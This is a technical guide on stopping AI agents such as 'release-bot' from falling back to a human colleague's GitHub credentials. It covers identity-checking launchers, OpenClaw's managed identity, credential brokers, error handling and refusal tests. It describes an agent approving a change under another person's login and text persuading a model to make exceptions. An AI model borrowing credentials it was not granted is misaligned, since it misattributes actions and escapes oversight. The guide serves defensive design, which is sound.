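2. The engineer on call checks that nobody revoked the token deliberately.
3. She confirms with her own security key and allows an emergency account to publish this one version within the next 30 minutes.
4. The system alerts the rest of the team and records the engineer, release-bot and the reason.
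5. Another engineer reviews the publication the next day.

The second step adds what Saltzer and Schroeder call a prescript, a rule that people must follow before they get access. This gives someone the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. If release-bot could open the emergency account after any error, the account would be just another place to look for a credential. The account also shouldn't depend on the login service that has failed. The team should practise using the account because, in Amazon's experience, a path nobody uses is likely to fail when someone needs it.

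**A warning line** does much less. The Raxx wrapper prints one on the agent's machine. Putting it somewhere more visible helps readers but doesn't change the recorded principal. Molecule AI tried this with a program that adds an agent's name to the text of comments, issues and pull requests, and also writes a local audit entry. Colleagues can then see which agent wrote a comment, unless something bypasses the program or copies the label.

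GitHub attributes an approval to the account that submitted it, regardless of any comment attached. If release-bot approved its own change with Alice's login and added the comment "submitted by release-bot", an attentive colleague might notice, but GitHub would still count the approval as Alice's and allow the merge.

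## How is an agent built to stop rather than borrow a credential?

A comment on a false approval comes too late, because GitHub has already counted the approval as Alice's. To keep her name out of the record, the software has to confirm whose credential it holds before running a command. This check can be done by a launcher, a small program that release-bot asks to run each command. The launcher either runs the command as release-bot or refuses.

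### The refusal procedure

```text
expected = config.github_account_id       # release-bot's account number

token = secret_store.get("github/release-bot")
if token is empty:  stop("no credential")

env = only the variables the command needs
env.GH_TOKEN = token

actual = ask GitHub which account owns token
if GitHub doesn't confirm an account:  stop("identity not confirmed")
if actual.id != expected:              stop("wrong account")

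run(command, env)
```

The configuration file identifies the expected principal by account number, because a username can change. release-bot must not be able to edit this file, or it could name Alice as the expected principal.

The launcher then requests only release-bot's credential and has no fallback. On the night of the false approval, the secret store returned an empty value, so this launcher would have stopped before starting gh.

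Next, the launcher builds a fresh set of environment variables for the command. This is safer than deleting known tokens, since a new tool may read a variable that nobody thought to delete. gh uses a token in GH_TOKEN before any stored login, so it won't use Alice's. But release-bot's old script set GH_TOKEN itself. An engineer has to remove that line, or the script could replace the good token with an empty value after the launcher's checks.

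Checking the token's owner with GitHub catches a different mistake. If someone saved Alice's token in the secret store under release-bot's name, the token would work but belong to the wrong account. The check doesn't show what the token is allowed to do. A GitHub App has no ordinary user account, so its launcher would check the App and its installation instead.

If the account numbers match, the launcher runs the command with the token it has just checked. If the token expires between the check and the command, gh still sends it, GitHub rejects it, and the command fails without using Alice's login.

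The procedure checks only identity. A launcher could publish the wrong version under the right identity, so the team still needs reviews and narrow permissions.

### OpenClaw's managed identity

OpenClaw, the software for running agents, has an optional feature that works much like this launcher, which its *Configuration* calls a managed GitHub identity. An administrator connects a GitHub account, and OpenClaw saves its login in a private profile. The administrator should sign in as release-bot, because approving the connection as Alice makes her the managed identity.

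Before each command that OpenClaw's own runner starts on the machine, it does the following:

1. It reads the selected profile and checks that it is usable.
2. It sets gh's default server to the one the profile belongs to.
3. It puts the token in the new process's environment and clears the three other variables where gh might find one.
4. It starts the command.

OpenClaw blocks the command before it starts if the profile is missing, has no token, belongs to the wrong server or is insecure. It applies the same check to commands that might call gh indirectly, as release-bot's script does.

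OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, can also publish an agent's work by pushing a branch and opening a pull request with the selected account. If that account's profile is missing, the Gateway can't switch to the machine's own GitHub login. The status display then shows "configured_unavailable" instead of the name of whoever is logged in on the machine.

The managed login's tokens last about eight hours. OpenClaw renews them early and confirms the account number with GitHub at each renewal. According to its documentation, it also checks the saved profile before each command. A launcher that confirms the account number with GitHub before every command would also catch a token that someone had swapped since the last renewal, but it would have to make an extra request each time.

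### What OpenClaw's design leaves open

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the managed identity is off by default, so a team that never selects one still gets gh's ordinary lookup and may get Alice's login.

For commands on the local machine, a managed identity applies to gh but not to Git's own network connections. If the repository on release-bot's machine uses Alice's SSH key, `git push` will upload as Alice while gh opens the pull request as release-bot. OpenClaw does supply Git's login on its cloud workers, the temporary remote machines it can use for a task.

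Programs running under the same operating-system user can read the profile files. For teams that need protection from a hostile program, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox, a dedicated machine or a dedicated user. An administrator can let a sandboxed agent use its managed identity, but code in that sandbox can then read the token, and OpenClaw's security audit shows a warning.

Changing the selected identity doesn't revoke the old one. Running commands keep their token until they exit or the token expires, and someone has to withdraw the authorisation separately at GitHub.

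The project has also closed a gap involving OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can run inside OpenClaw and has its own way of starting commands. In an earlier version of its documentation, OpenClaw warned that these commands received the location of the private profile but not the token. If the profile disappeared, gh could fall back to the operating system's keyring, where Alice's login might be. When an administrator has selected a managed identity, OpenClaw now disables Codex's own shell and sends the commands through OpenClaw's protected runner.

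That correction matters beyond OpenClaw because a launcher protects only the commands that pass through it. The design is a good model, but the evidence for it comes from the project's own description. Teams should therefore test the version they have installed.

### Why isn't an instruction enough?

The simplest safeguard, a line in release-bot's instructions saying "Never use Alice's token," would not have prevented the false approval, because gh selected the token and doesn't read the model's instructions.

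A script that comes with an agent's tools could also use Alice's login before any information about that use reaches the model. Many agents load "skills", which are packages of written instructions and scripts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a skill running on the user's own machine can often reach environment variables and credential files without specific permission for any of them.

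Even when the model makes the choice, an instruction is weak protection. The model may decide that an urgent release justifies an exception, or text in a web page or bug report may persuade it to make one. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) concludes that a model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point". *Agent Authenticator* (2026) also objects to controls that an agent "can be talked out of", and proposes holding a separate key for each service in hardware.

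Instructing release-bot to stop is still worthwhile, because it may then waste less time searching for another credential. But if release-bot can't read Alice's token, the team doesn't have to rely on it to follow the instruction.

### A separate user, a container or a broker

There are several ways to put Alice's login out of reach, and each can fail through a different human mistake.

| Arrangement | What the agent can't read | How Alice's name can still enter the log |
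|---|---|---|
| Separate system user | Private files under Alice's own user account | She logs in to GitHub while working as the agent's user |
| Container without personal logins | Files on the machine that nobody has shared with the container | Someone shares her home folder or gives the container access to her SSH keys |
| Broker that holds the credentials | The tokens themselves | Someone gives the broker her token |

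A **separate system user** is the simplest choice. On Linux, for example, Claude Code saves its login in a file that only its owner can read and change. The protection fails if release-bot has administrator rights, or if Alice repairs the machine as release-bot's user, which is how her login got there. She should use her own system account, or log out of GitHub when she finishes and check that the login is gone.

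A **container** gives a program its own view of the file system, so the team can start release-bot in one that has never held a personal login. A fresh container for every run would also discard anything an engineer left in the last one. A faulty script could still leak release-bot's own token, which is readable inside the container.

A **broker** keeps the token out of the agent's environment altogether. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for the company's agent sandboxes. When an agent in the sandbox contacts GitHub, the process works like this:

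1. The agent's request carries a placeholder where the token should be.
2. A proxy on the host machine intercepts the request and looks up the credential for that destination.
3. The proxy inserts the real token and forwards the request.

A broker can also limit what an agent does with a credential it never sees. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare in which the broker restricts the destinations, number and size of requests. The design followed an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, configuration files that any user could read, and project folders. An attacker who took over an agent could still send requests through the broker, but couldn't steal the tokens.

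An agent using a hidden token still acts under the token owner's account. Docker suggests supplying the GitHub credential with `gh auth token`, which prints the token of the account logged in to gh on the host. If that account is Alice's, her token stays secret, but GitHub still records what the agent does with it under her name.

The proxy runs this command again after 55 minutes by default. If release-bot's account is logged in on the host and Alice switches gh to her own account for a repair, the proxy could start sending release-bot's requests as Alice within an hour, even though nobody has changed the sandbox. The launcher's check with GitHub is therefore just as necessary with a broker.

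Docker also gives the sandbox access to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs requests with them. Although release-bot couldn't copy Alice's key, it could use the SSH agent to push code or sign commits as her.

A broker can also have its own fallback. Docker's *Credentials*, an earlier version of the guide, listed two credential stores and a "host shell fallback". The newer guide no longer lists the host shell fallback, but if a service has both an API key and an OAuth login, the proxy uses the key and falls back to the login. A team should check that both credentials belong to the same account.

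*Credential Broker & Token Vending*, an engineer's account of a small agent platform, describes a broker that gives agents one-hour GitHub App tokens for the particular repositories they request. Under its stricter rule, the broker rejects the whole request if any part exceeds the agent's configured permissions. The engineer had considered granting the allowed part, but an agent with a reduced token might start a job and fail halfway through.

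The evidence that brokers work comes mostly from small tests by their designers. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker of about 160 lines of Python blocked four kinds of simulated attack, including a confused deputy, all of which succeeded without it. The basic mechanism can therefore be simple, but the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the broker.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the broker. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, runs the agent in a sandbox whose only route out is through the proxy. If release-bot could find Alice's login and reach GitHub directly, the broker could not stop it from using that login.

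For release-bot alone, a container without personal logins and a launcher with one narrow token would probably be enough. A broker is more useful once a company has many agents, or has credentials that would do serious damage if they leaked.

### Which errors should stop the agent?

A credential can fail for reasons unrelated to permission, so the launcher should choose its response by the type of error and never change the principal.

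| What happened | Usual sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The token expired | 401, and the expiry time has passed | Refresh it for the same account, and stop if the refresh fails |
| The service refused permission | 403 | Stop and ask whoever grants the permission |
| The agent reached a rate limit | 429, or a 403 that mentions the limit | Wait, or use another key of the same account if the rules allow it |
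| The network failed | No answer | Retry a few times with longer waits, then stop |
| Anything else | A 401 before the expiry time, or an unknown code | Stop |

A 401 before the expiry time belongs in the last row because someone may have revoked the token.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles an expired login to Anthropic's own service (not to GitHub) in roughly this way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code warns the user at startup if the login expires within three days. Once the login has expired and Claude Code can't refresh it, every request to the model fails with a message asking the user to sign in. An unattended session makes no further progress until someone does.

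Claude Code also handles a refusal differently from a missing response. Its Remote Control feature lets a user follow a session from another device. Anthropic explains that if the login service doesn't answer a refresh request, Remote Control keeps running and tries again while its current credential is valid. It stops if the service rejects the login or if someone signs in to a different account on the machine.

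According to the documentation, however, requests stop after a rejected refresh only if there is "no other saved credential". Claude Code looks for credentials in seven sources in a fixed order, so it may continue with a second credential if the machine holds one. An administrator can restrict it to claude.ai logins from particular organisations, and it then exits at startup if the login belongs to any other. That check would stop it from using an engineer's private account, but not a colleague's account in the same company.

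Changing keys can be reasonable only when an agent hits a rate limit. OpenClaw's *Authentication* describes such a rotation for the keys that agents use to reach language models. OpenClaw tries the next key only when the error message indicates a rate limit or an exhausted quota, so it doesn't switch keys when one has been revoked.

OpenClaw's list holds keys for one provider, but those keys may come from several accounts. Nous Research's *Credential Pools* describes a similar rotation for the company's agent, Hermes, also among keys for "the same provider". If Alice's personal key is on either list, heavy use alone can make the agent switch to it, which makes her the principal. A team should label each key with its account and let the software rotate only among keys with the same label.

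Switching between keys in the same account helps only if the service limits requests separately for each key. If the limit applies to the whole account, a second key will hit it too, and a key that does work probably belongs to somebody else.

After a network failure, the agent also has to avoid repeating a request that the service may already have carried out. When OpenClaw loses contact while publishing, it returns to the original request and checks what happened. It waits one minute before the next attempt, then two, then four, up to thirty. It never automatically repeats a request to post a review comment, because the first request may have arrived.

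### What should the agent report when it stops?

The launcher should write a log entry that someone can act on without reading the whole session. On the night of the false approval, it could have written this:

```text
time             03:00:12
event            stopped before start
expected         release-bot (account 48213907)
recognised       not checked
credential       github/release-bot
what failed      secret store returned an empty value
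not done         approving review of pull request 218
already done     pull request 218 opened
requests sent    none
who can repair   platform engineer on call
session          7f3a
```

The "recognised" line shows the account that GitHub returned, if the launcher got far enough to check. If someone had stored the wrong token, the line would read "alice", and the engineer would know to look in the secret store. After a lost connection, "requests sent" might read "one, outcome unknown", and the engineer would know to check GitHub before running the job again.

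Like an approval record, the entry names the credential but never includes the token. Error messages can leak secrets because a program may print the value it failed to use. When a credential contains a character that Claude Code can't send, Anthropic builds the error description from fixed phrases and character counts, so the credential's value never appears in it.

The person on call needs a shorter message:

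> release-bot did not review pull request 218 because its GitHub token is missing. The platform engineer on call can issue a new one. The pull request still needs a review from someone other than release-bot.

The last sentence matters because release-bot can't approve its own pull request, even with a new token. An engineer who reads only "token missing" might replace the token and be woken again a few minutes later because the pull request still needs approval.

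release-bot itself should receive a plain statement that the command did not run, that it shouldn't look for another credential, and which tasks it may continue. A fixed code for the reason helps other software react. When someone removes a model provider's login from OpenClaw, for example, it aborts the affected runs and labels them "auth-revoked", so that connected programs can show why they ended.

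### Testing the refusal

A test is convincing only if the agent has a working login to borrow. The team should create a test account, called test-alice here, because using Alice's real account would put false entries in her history. It should leave a login for test-alice where Alice left hers, run the old script with an empty token in a trial repository, and confirm that a review appears under test-alice's name. Without that check, a clean result might only mean that the planted login was broken.

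With the launcher in place, the team can work through these cases:

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Leave release-bot's working token in place | The command runs, and GitHub records release-bot |
| Delete the token | The launcher stops before contacting GitHub |
| Use an expired token | GitHub rejects it, and the launcher stops unless it can refresh the token for release-bot |
| Store test-alice's token under release-bot's name | The launcher finds the wrong account and stops |
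| Remove one of release-bot's permissions | GitHub refuses the command, and nothing tries again as someone else |
| Cut the network before the identity check | The launcher retries, then stops |
| Cut the network after the command has sent its request | The log marks the outcome as unknown, and nothing repeats the request until someone or something has checked |

The deleted and the expired token need separate tests because only an empty GH_TOKEN lets gh go on to a stored login.

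After each test, someone should check both GitHub's record and the launcher's to confirm that test-alice has no new review, comment, pull request or push. In the test with her token, a log that includes read requests may show one harmless request under her name, because the launcher has to send the token to GitHub once to find out who owns it. The team should also repeat the tests with `git push`, because Git may use a different credential from gh.

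Unlike a launcher, which follows the same steps every time, a language model may behave differently from one run to the next. If release-bot's model ignores the planted login in 20 independent runs, its true rate of using the login could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Checking whether the login is readable at all is more informative. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend evaluating both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible.

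An article about Docker's sandbox on DZone, a site for software developers, describes one such check. The tester searched the agent's environment variables for words such as "secret" and "token" and found nothing, although the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session. A team should also search the files that release-bot's user can read, and try the keyring and any SSH agent.

The tests need repeating after software updates. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code could switch mid-session from a token the user had set to one from a stored login. It now keeps the user's token, even after a 401. A team that had tested only the older version would be wrong about how the current one behaves, and a later update could restore a fallback that an earlier one had removed.
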